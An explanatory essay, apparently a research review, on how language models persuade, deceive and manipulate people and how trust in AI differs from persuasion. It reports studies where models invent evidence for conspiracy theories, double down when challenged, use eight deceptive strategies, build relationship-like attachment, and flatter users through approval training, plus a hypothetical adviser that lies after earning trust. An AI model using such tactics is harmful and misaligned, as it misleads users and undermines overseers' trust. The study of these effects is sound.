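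The last route is to make more claims than the listener can check. In the first three experiments by Costello and colleagues, the model made about 12 concrete, checkable claims in a typical conversation of five to six minutes, which is too many to look up while still talking. Simon's finding that answers with more facts changed more minds suggests that volume helps to persuade, though facts can also persuade because they are relevant. Objecting may only prompt more claims. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports a study of 244 management consultants in which models that users challenged added more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering their analyses, even when the analysis was wrong.

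### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that selective information can steer even someone who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is doing, not just someone who is careless or short of time.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she has no preference, and by assumption she convicts, as the prosecutor wants.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

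Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If the investigation reveals the truth in every case, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation, one that always flags a guilty defendant but also flags an innocent one with probability 3/7. The share of defendants it flags is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

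A flag raises the probability of guilt to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, just enough for the judge to convict. A defendant without a flag is innocent. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows only 30% are guilty. If the investigation flagged innocent people any more often, a flag would leave the probability below 0.5 and she would acquit everyone.

| Out of 100 defendants | No investigation | Fully revealing investigation | The prosecutor's best investigation |
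|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty people convicted (of 30) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Innocent people convicted (of 70) | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total convictions | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 100 | 70 |

The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's investigation. With it, she convicts 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

Her average belief doesn't change either. She puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%, which averages to her starting belief of 0.3. Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, guarantees this for any investigation whose design she understands. The prosecutor gains by making the evidence just strong enough to convict in as many cases as possible. A persuasion test that recorded only the average change in belief would score him zero, even though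 convictions rose from none to 60%.

A stricter judge is harder to steer. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, the prosecutor can obtain convictions in at most a third of cases (0.3 / 0.9), and she convicts about 3 innocent people per 100 defendants instead of 30.

On most accounts, the prosecutor has not manipulated the judge. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The prosecutor has the incentive and the intent, but nothing is covert, since the judge knows the purpose and design of the investigation. Whether she is harmed depends on the comparison. One definition the paper discusses counts an action as harmful only if the person would have been better off without it, and the judge would have been right just as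 often without the investigation. She is worse off only compared with a fully revealing investigation, which the prosecutor had no duty to order. The people harmed are the 30 innocent defendants, and nobody tried to persuade them of anything. The judge has not been deceived either, since she holds no false belief, yet her verdicts serve the prosecutor's aim and are no more accurate than before.

The answer changes if the judge doesn't know how the prosecutor chose his evidence. Suppose she wrongly believes that investigations never make mistakes. The prosecutor can then order an investigation that flags every defendant, report each flag truthfully and win every case, and she will be right only 30% of the time. Most chatbot users are closer to this second judge, because companies usually hide the system prompt. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*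 (2026) tests warnings as a remedy. One warning told participants that chatbots may have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. Another also told them which side the chatbot had been instructed to argue for, which is close to what the first judge knows.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies the theory to AI. It reports that revealing part of the information often persuades better than revealing all or none of it, without any deception. A chatbot can also look at all the evidence and then withhold some of it, whereas the prosecutor must report whatever he finds.

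### Arguing for conspiracy theories with and without lies

Costello and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on how much harmful persuasion remains in practice when a model stops lying. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. Another language model fact-checked the theories and classed 91% of them as false.

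The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The third also used the standard version, but with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth allowed invented evidence again and compared four newer models, all since superseded.

| Experiment and model | Participants | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | False claims when told to argue for it | Conversations in which the model did argue for it |
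|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 points | 26.5% | 97% |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | 22.8% | 97% |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | 5.9% | 85% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 across the four models | +23.2 | 40.7% | 97% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | | +16.1 | 88.6% | 88% |
| 4: Grok 4 | | +20.9 | 82.1% | 94% |
| 4: GPT-5.2 | | −14.0 | 3.6% | 21% |

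When the models could lie, truth had no clear advantage. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second, about as much as arguing for it raised belief. Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments of the model that promoted the theory as stronger and more informative than those of the debunking model, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. However, the debunking model moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for the promoting model.

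The instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The misleading effect fell for two reasons. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the conspiracy theory as instructed. It often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in this 15% of conversations. In the rest, it made a mostly truthful case for the theory, and its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

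That figure is uncertain. The third experiment was a separate study, and its participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second. But the debunking effect hardly changed between the two, which suggests that the age difference did not matter much. The model may also have complied more readily when the theory was easier to defend honestly. And since 5.9% of its claims were still false, not all of the remaining effect came from true statements. Even so, in the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first, second and third experiments.

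The fourth experiment also suggests that models that lie more are not necessarily more persuasive. Claude made false claims about half as often as Gemini or Grok and raised belief the most, though the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had received the instruction to be accurate. When it was supposed to promote the theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%.

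Corrections worked well. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, from a model that had read the whole conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and few people receive one like that in ordinary life. It also worked by rebutting false claims, and there are fewer of those to rebut when an AI palters, or misleads with true statements.

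The effect on what people would say in public was much more lopsided. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points, too little to rule out chance, and with Gemini there was no significant change. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe.

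### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; first circulated with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author) used quiz questions with definite answers. Of 1,242 people recruited online, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and could earn money for correct answers. Some worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader and some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards the right or wrong answer. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

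| | Chose the persuader's answer: Claude | Chose the persuader's answer: human | Accuracy with Claude | Accuracy with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Steering towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so the first two columns don't show that truth is far more persuasive. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. These figures don't show that falsehood is more persuasive either, because the high baseline left less room to improve than to get worse. The result was similar in a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, where accuracy rose from 75.3% to 83.6% with truthful persuasion and fell to 57.8% with deceptive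 persuasion.

Liu and colleagues call persuasion "deceptive" when it aims at a wrong answer. They did not check whether each statement was true, so the study cannot show how much of the damage required lies. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat and the humans about 14, but length no longer clearly explained Claude's advantage in persuasion once the analysis controlled for other features of the text. Words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "definitely", explained part of the advantage, and a persuader can add them to a true statement as easily as to a false one.

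Quiz takers also became more resistant to both models with practice. For each additional question, the share who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points, while the share who followed it to a right answer hardly changed.

Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether truth or falsehood persuades better. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues chose reasoning questions that students in a preliminary test got right only 47% of the time, which removes most of the advantage that truth had in Liu and colleagues' quiz. They found limited evidence that models were more persuasive when arguing for the truth, and only among participants who were already very confident of their answer. The MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised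 trial in which deceptive explanations from a chatbot could persuade people more than accurate ones did.

### Eight deceptive strategies against plain facts

Yeo and colleagues directly compared different kinds of deception with honest argument in a study published at CHI 2026, a human–computer interaction conference. They first analysed 3,360 arguments by Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models that were free to deceive, and grouped the tricks they found into eight strategies. Only two of the eight rely on falsification. The other six involve concealing something relevant or equivocating, which means presenting things in a misleading or evasive way.

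| Strategy | What it does | Type of distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or presents only part of the data | Falsification |
| Authority misuse | Invents credentials or quotes experts out of context | Falsification |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the claim vague and challenges others to disprove it | Concealment |
| Appeal to social norms | Relies on majority opinion or tradition instead of reasons | Concealment |
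| Logical fallacies | Draws a conclusion that the premises do not support | Equivocation |
| Topic manipulation | Attacks the opponent or a distorted version of their view | Equivocation |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses strong feelings to replace judgement | Equivocation |
| Manipulative framing | Uses loaded words, metaphors and emphasis | Equivocation |

They then randomly divided 602 people into ten groups of about 60. Eight groups read arguments that each used one strategy, one group read arguments that combined three, and a control group read arguments containing only accurate facts. Each person read ten arguments on topics such as self-driving cars and lab-grown meat, each written by Claude Sonnet 4 and 250 to 300 words long. Half the arguments supported the reader's existing view and half opposed it.

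Only two of the eight strategies clearly changed opinions more than plain facts did, and only when the argument opposed the reader's view. Information manipulation moved readers in the intended direction 69.7% of the time, and uncertainty exploitation did so 57.3% of the time. The figure for authority misuse, the other strategy based on falsification, was 39.7%. With about 60 people in each group, the study could have missed smaller differences, so it doesn't rule out an added effect from the other six strategies.

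Testing for lies alone could miss effective strategies like uncertainty exploitation, which beat honest facts and need not contain any false statements. The most effective strategy, information manipulation, covers both inventing data and selecting from real data, so the study cannot show which of the two made it effective. Interviews with ten further participants suggest that the false numbers sometimes mattered less than the story around them. One participant dismissed a statistic as absurdly high but still thought the general claim could be true. Another doubted the figures in an argument for banning petrol cars but still moved from strong opposition to neutral.

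### What a truth requirement can and cannot remove

The experiments with conspiracy theories are a good argument for targeting deception. A short instruction to be accurate removed more than half of the misleading effect and left debunking intact, and GPT-5.2 behaved in much the same way without the instruction. False claims are also relatively easy to test for. Costello and colleagues used software to fact-check 95,707 claims from their first three experiments. The AI Security Institute found that more persuasive models were less accurate, which is another reason to check for false claims.

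The instruction worked partly because the theories were nearly all false, so accurate facts tended to count against them. Many decisions have no false option. There are plenty of true things to say for either of the bank's two funds, for example, and a chatbot that had to be truthful could still lead with the possible 25% gain, describe the possible loss as ordinary volatility and spend three paragraphs on the benefits of long-term growth. In JANUS, which used decisions of this kind, every model worked from true facts but slanted how it framed and ordered them, including GPT-5.4, a successor to the model that had refused to promote conspiracy theories.

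Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion it supports. Fact-checking tests local truth. A test for selective truth has to compare the impression a message gives with the impression all the relevant evidence would give. JANUS could do this only because its creators had fixed the evidence in advance. For a real investment or election, someone would first have to decide which facts a fair adviser would mention, and people who disagree about how to invest or vote will often disagree about which facts to include.

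## How trust differs from persuasion

Persuasion happens at a particular time, while trust, which means relying on a source without checking it, can last for years without changing any opinion. Most people who ask a chatbot about an investment will never find out which facts it left out. They cannot weigh those facts, so in practice they decide whether to trust the chatbot.

### Trust and mere reliance

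Much of the modern philosophy of trust goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which separates trust from mere reliance. Reliance means counting on people to act in a certain way, for whatever reason, while trust, in Baier's account, means depending on their good will. For example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Reliance can also survive the loss of trust. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food at the local shop may have to keep buying there, despite their suspicion.

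Baier adds that people usually trust someone with a particular thing and leave that person some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple may mean well, but has gone beyond what the parents entrusted. Similarly, a customer might trust a bank's chatbot to explain fees but not to choose a fund.

Later philosophers objected that relying on someone's good will is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any good will, and Richard Holton that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes several alternatives. For Holton, trusting people means relying on them while being ready to feel betrayed. For Katherine Hawley, it means relying on them to meet a commitment,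 whatever their motive. Many of these writers treat the possibility of betrayal as the distinguishing feature of trust, although *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that Baier's condition was weaker, requiring only that a person could be "betrayed, or at least let down".

These accounts fit software badly, because a chatbot has no obvious good will and may not be able to make a commitment. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Karen Jones's 1996 view that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, including artificial ones. Some philosophers go further and call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense", according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026). The review adds that ordinary people don't share this view. Participants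 in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that does not require its object to be an agent. Climbers who trust a rope generally do not question whether it will hold, though they can if something seems wrong. Nguyen presents this as one form of trust among others. It is the closest to the sense used here, and it suits AI testing because researchers can observe whether people check a system's output.

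Whether a particular case counts as trust depends on the definition. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that Kant's neighbours merely relied on him by Baier's definition, but trusted him by Nguyen's once they stopped checking. Viehoff also notes that if the word "trust" were reserved for agents, people could no longer say that they distrust an AI system.

### Trust and trustworthiness

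Trust is an attitude of the person relying on someone or something, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever they rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified if it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if its target is in fact trustworthy. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded, and vice versa.

| | The chatbot gives honest, competent advice | The chatbot does not |
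|---|---|---|
| **The customer has good evidence for trusting it** | It has answered checkable questions correctly for a year and still does: justified and well-grounded | It has the same good record, but last night the bank told it to push the risky fund: justified but misplaced |
| **The customer has poor evidence** | The customer likes its friendly tone, and the advice happens to be sound: well-grounded by luck | The customer likes its friendly tone, and the advice serves the bank: unjustified and misplaced |

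The case in the top right cell is the most worrying for AI, because the customer has done nothing wrong. A company can change a system prompt in minutes without telling anyone, and a year of evidence about the old chatbot is then of little use in judging the new one.

Distrust can be misplaced too. A customer who ignores an accurate warning about fees loses both the money and the knowledge.

Developers can work on a system's trustworthiness directly, but Everett and colleagues argue that developers cannot program trust, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they notice. For example, the evidence is mixed on whether making a system's workings easier to interpret increases trust in it. The review also separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, which includes its sincerity. If the bank's chatbot gets every figure right, it could deserve trust in its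 performance but not in its morality.

### Before, during and after persuasion

Trust can make persuasion easier. A customer who trusts their bank may accept a recommendation that a stranger would have to defend at length. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that the people language models persuaded most tended to trust the models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. This is a correlation, so trust may have made these people easier to persuade, or it may be common among people who are easy to persuade anyway.

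A persuader can also build trust on purpose, as a means of persuasion. Baier remarks that trust is always an invitation to confidence tricksters. A chatbot selling an investment fund could give friendly, accurate help with small matters for weeks before mentioning the fund. None of those earlier messages would be false or even persuasive.

Finally, trust can result from a conversation and outlast it. A customer who liked the advice about the fund may come back for advice about a pension and check it less carefully. Trust in AI rose in the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, but a single session cannot show whether the increase lasts.

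### A month with relationship-seeking models

The UK's AI Security Institute treats relationship-seeking as a capability separate from persuasion and deception, and ran the largest experiment so far on how it affects people over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned British adults to five versions of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. The versions differed only in how strongly they sought a relationship, for instance by simulating emotion, claiming lived experience or gradually disclosing more about "themselves".

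To set the strength, the researchers used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations. Larger multiples of the vector made the model warmer. At +1 it was intensely sociable, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was formal and distant. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, the vector could be adjusted in small, even steps, and participants could not easily talk the model out of it.

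In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic (emotional and personal matters, or British policy) and whether the model could use a participant's earlier chats.

| Outcome, on scales from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
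|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | about 11 points higher |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | about 4 points higher |
| How helpful the model was | no clear difference (+0.2) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |

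People came to like the relationship-seeking models less over time and slowly came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. Yet sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, especially with the relationship-seeking models, even as people felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a divergence between wanting and liking, which psychologists associate with dependence. They found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person fell into this group.

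Attachment, engagement and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking setting of 0.5, and the most intense version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3 on the same scale, not far from the peak. A month with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing.

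The evidence for "wanting" here is mostly self-reported, and the rise in sadness came largely in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The one behavioural measure was whether participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did. People who had talked to it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

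The study did not measure trust directly. Its closest measure was reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information. People relied slightly more on the warm models but did not rate them as more helpful. The topic of conversation had a larger effect. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed policy, but rated it 4.3 points less helpful. If reliance can rise while perceived helpfulness falls, people's reliance on a system is poor evidence that the system deserves it.

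### Persuasion without trust, and trust without persuasion

Suppose a customer thinks the bank's chatbot is just trying to sell products. The chatbot points out that the customer's current fund charges 2% a year. The customer confirms this in the fund's own documents and switches funds, still distrusting the chatbot. This is persuasion without trust, because the customer relied on evidence they had checked rather than on the chatbot's word. Another customer lets the chatbot move money between accounts each month and never opens the statements. That customer trusts the chatbot a good deal, but it has not argued for anything or changed any opinion.

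In experiments, people sometimes trust one adviser less than another but are persuaded about equally by both. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some of the 189 participants in the first study that it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the supposed human as more trustworthy overall, but the advice changed their answers about equally under either label. *Dissociated Responses to AI* reports the same pattern in two surveys, where AI advice was as persuasive as human advice even though respondents consistently trusted the AI less.

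The second study, with 490 participants, made the AI's failings obvious. Participants first asked a system called AdviceAI questions, and it gave half of them absurd replies. It told one participant, whose teammates were not doing their share of the work, to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. The group that received absurd replies rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while the group that received sensible replies rated it at 38. AdviceAI then gave both groups the same sensible-sounding advice on one of the dilemmas. Those who had seen the absurd replies still trusted it less, but the researchers found no sign that it persuaded them less.

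The third study counts against the conclusion that people judged the reasons on their merits. Its 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option, with good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones (such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated). The recommendation without reasons, lengthened with a restatement of the dilemma, worked as well as the one with good reasons. The ridiculous reasons moved people about seven points away from the selfish option on a 100-point scale, which the researchers had not predicted. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one answer at a time, as long as it "seems good enough".

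People in these studies therefore behaved as if they trusted an adviser that they rated as untrustworthy. This is persuasion without trust if trust means the rating, but not if it means the behaviour. Everett and colleagues note that when researchers measure how someone changes a judgement after AI advice, some call the change persuasion and others call it behavioural trust.

Deference doesn't explain all AI persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested what a model needs to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling it to supply relevant facts without trying to persuade made no detectable difference, and belief still fell by 11.6 points. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments made its effect about seven points smaller. If people had simply deferred to the AI, taking away the facts should have mattered less. The result may differ from the case of the uncle's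 laptop because facts can count against a conspiracy theory, whereas someone deciding about the laptop already knows all the facts that matter.

People can also be easier to persuade because they don't think the AI is worth arguing with. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model always argued for the side they had not chosen, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. They apparently saw little point in trying to change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many explained that it cannot really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded.

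This explanation does not require people to trust the AI more than they would a person. But someone who has given up arguing looks much like someone who trusts, so a researcher who treats a lack of objections as trust could confuse the two. The finding may also help explain why the label made no difference to persuasion in the first study by Landes and colleagues, where participants read four sentences of advice and had no opportunity to argue.

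### Deference to a very capable adviser

Researchers who worry about much more capable AI disagree about whether trust in an AI system should be classed as a form of persuasion. Some argue that the main danger is trust rather than clever rhetoric. For example, a minister's AI system might give excellent advice for years, including warnings that the minister ignored and that turned out to be right. Believing the system will usually be in the minister's interest, and colleagues who stop to check everything will fall behind. If the system then lies once about something important, the lie will look just like its good advice, and the minister will have little reason to question it. The system may also summarise the minister's documents and choose which objections the minister sees.

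Critics reply that this is deference to competence, and that calling it persuasion directs attention to the wrong problem, because the system in the story need not be especially good at changing minds. Human technical advisers already have considerable influence and their own biases, and democracies have survived them. The response is that each human adviser reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the checking themselves, while one AI system could advise a whole government and do much of the checking too.

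The critics are right about why the lie works, but they may be wrong to say it isn't persuasion. The lie changes the minister's belief through influence the minister could in principle have resisted, so it is persuasion in the wide sense, as well as deception. But the minister believes it because of the system's record, so making the system less eloquent would hardly help. A system that deserves the trust would help, as would an independent way to check it. The minister's trust is justified but misplaced, like that of the customer whose bank rewrote the system prompt overnight.

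The AdviceAI experiment is some evidence against the idea that a good record makes an AI more persuasive, since a terrible record did not make it measurably less persuasive. But the record consisted of three exchanges and the stakes were imaginary, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of years of advice on which someone's career depends.

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes based a definition of persuasion on trust. Barnes imagined warning people that they are about to meet an AI that has a simulated human appearance, can fake convincing footage, and might deceive or manipulate them. They then talk to it for as long as they want. The AI has "highly competent persuasion" if, about half the time, they end up trusting it more than their other sources of information and would keep choosing it over them for the next few days.

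Barnes also described two weaker versions. In one, a person becomes attached to a companion over some months, and it then affects their opinions as a charismatic partner might. In the other, an assistant is so reliable on everyday matters people can check that they also turn to it on matters they cannot check, and let it filter their news. The second is very close to the minister's adviser, so Barnes's use of "persuasion" includes the deference that the critics would exclude.

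Such a definition has the advantage of capturing power over future beliefs, whatever those turn out to be. But if an AI talked someone into one disastrous investment and left them suspicious of the AI afterwards, it would fail Barnes's test, even though it had persuaded them in the ordinary sense.

### What persuasion tests and trust surveys miss

A persuasion test that ignores trust measures whether people change their minds, usually about one proposition after one conversation with an unfamiliar system. Two models could get the same score even if people came away from one ready to believe its next claim and from the other determined to check it. The test would also miss trust that a system had built but not yet used. In the relationship-seeking trials, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later on people's intention to seek AI companionship, but a month of conversations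 did, so testing only single conversations would have missed the effect.

A trust survey that doesn't also measure behaviour can underestimate or overestimate an AI system's influence. Participants who rated AdviceAI as untrustworthy still changed their answers after its advice, so the survey alone would have suggested that it had little influence over them. Everett and colleagues also describe the reverse, where people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the risks seem high. A more direct test would let people use a system for several weeks, then have it make a claim that matters to them and is easy to check, and record how many check it.

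## Telling manipulation apart from other persuasion

A good teacher and a swindler can get the same persuasion score, so anyone who uses such scores to assess risk needs a separate way to tell manipulation from harmless influence. Philosophers have proposed several criteria. Most of them correctly classify a villain like Shakespeare's Iago as manipulative, but they give different results for more ordinary behaviour, and most are written for a manipulator who is a person with intentions.

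### Three awkward cases

The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. Mike does not hide the guilt trip, and Janice cancels her visit.

The second case is charm. Suppose the bank's chatbot praises a customer's questions and responds warmly to their jokes, and the customer buys the risky fund partly to please it.

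In the third case, a company trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot starts agreeing with users and playing down bad news because such replies earn better ratings, though nobody at the company wanted this.

### Four criteria

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits misdirection and many deceptions well, and explains why people feel used when they find out. But Janice can see what her father is doing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure among the tactics that people commonly call manipulation. People can often tell when they are being charmed, too.

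In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk also objects to Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation succeeds only if the target stays unaware. On this view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer notices, even though he would have done exactly the same to a less alert buyer. Klenk argues that whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does. Otherwise, victims seem partly at fault for failing to notice, and governments have an excuse to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. The definition also makes testing awkward, because a tester could not classify a transcript without knowing what the reader had noticed. Counting attempts to hide influence as manipulation would solve this problem, but Mike's guilt trip would still not qualify.

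Robert Noggle's trickery account, which covers faulty emotions as well as false beliefs, does better with guilt trips, since guilt can be excessive. But philosophers disagree about whose standard determines whether a belief or emotion is faulty. Noggle's 1996 version uses the manipulator's own standards, so Mike is not manipulating Janice, because he thinks her guilt is appropriate. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which he is manipulating her if her guilt is out of proportion. Charm is harder to fit into the account, because warming to someone pleasant is not obviously a mistake. A chatbot that pretends to be fond of a customer does create a false belief, but it is manipulative because of the pretence rather than the charm.

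A third group of definitions describes manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. In the strict sense, this means producing behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Janice and the charmed customer don't fit this description, since both think about what to do. A looser reading counts any non-rational influence, which is far too broad. The Encyclopedia gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, and cites the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby on graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which can influence people who learn nothing new from them.

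Other philosophers think manipulation works against people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. On this view, Mike manipulates Janice if he deliberately gets her to give his worry more weight than it deserves, and the chatbot manipulates the customer if it uses the wish to please to distract the customer from questions about fees and losses. This view seems closer to what people object to in both cases, but a tester would have to decide how much weight each reason deserved.

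Klenk's own criterion is carelessness. Someone acts manipulatively if they meet two conditions:

1. They aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A salesman who sincerely believes that a car suits the buyer is still manipulative if he chose his pitch without caring whether it would show the buyer why. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care.

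The definition is broad enough to include parents who distract a small child and officials who choose a nudge only because it works. Klenk accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He also counts Mike's guilt trip as manipulation, but that is debatable. The parents' fear is a reason for Janice to consider, and Mike may have chosen his words because they reveal it.

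| Criterion | Open guilt trip | Charm | Chatbot trained on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Only if the customer does not notice it | Yes, unless the definition requires intent |
| Trickery | Not by Mike's own standards; yes if the guilt is objectively excessive | Only if it creates a faulty state, such as belief in fake affection | Yes by an objective standard, when users end up with false beliefs |
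| Working against reason | Yes, if the guilt distorts Janice's weighing of reasons | Yes, if the wish to please crowds out relevant reasons | Often, but Renzo's version requires intent |
| Carelessness | Yes according to Klenk, though debatable | Yes, if the charmer does not care about revealing reasons | Yes, if the system can be said to aim at anything |

Klenk's definition of manipulation as careless influence fits the third case best, because training a model on ratings favours whatever earns approval, whether or not it helps users see good reasons. But even his definition requires an aim, and the other criteria often require an intention.

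### Intent in AI systems

If manipulation requires intent, a tester has to show that a language model has intentions before showing that it manipulates anyone. If it doesn't, accidents may count. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, drop intent and put benefit in its place. They call a system's communication manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of three reasons:

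- The communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person adopted a faulty mental state.
- The person was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not complying.

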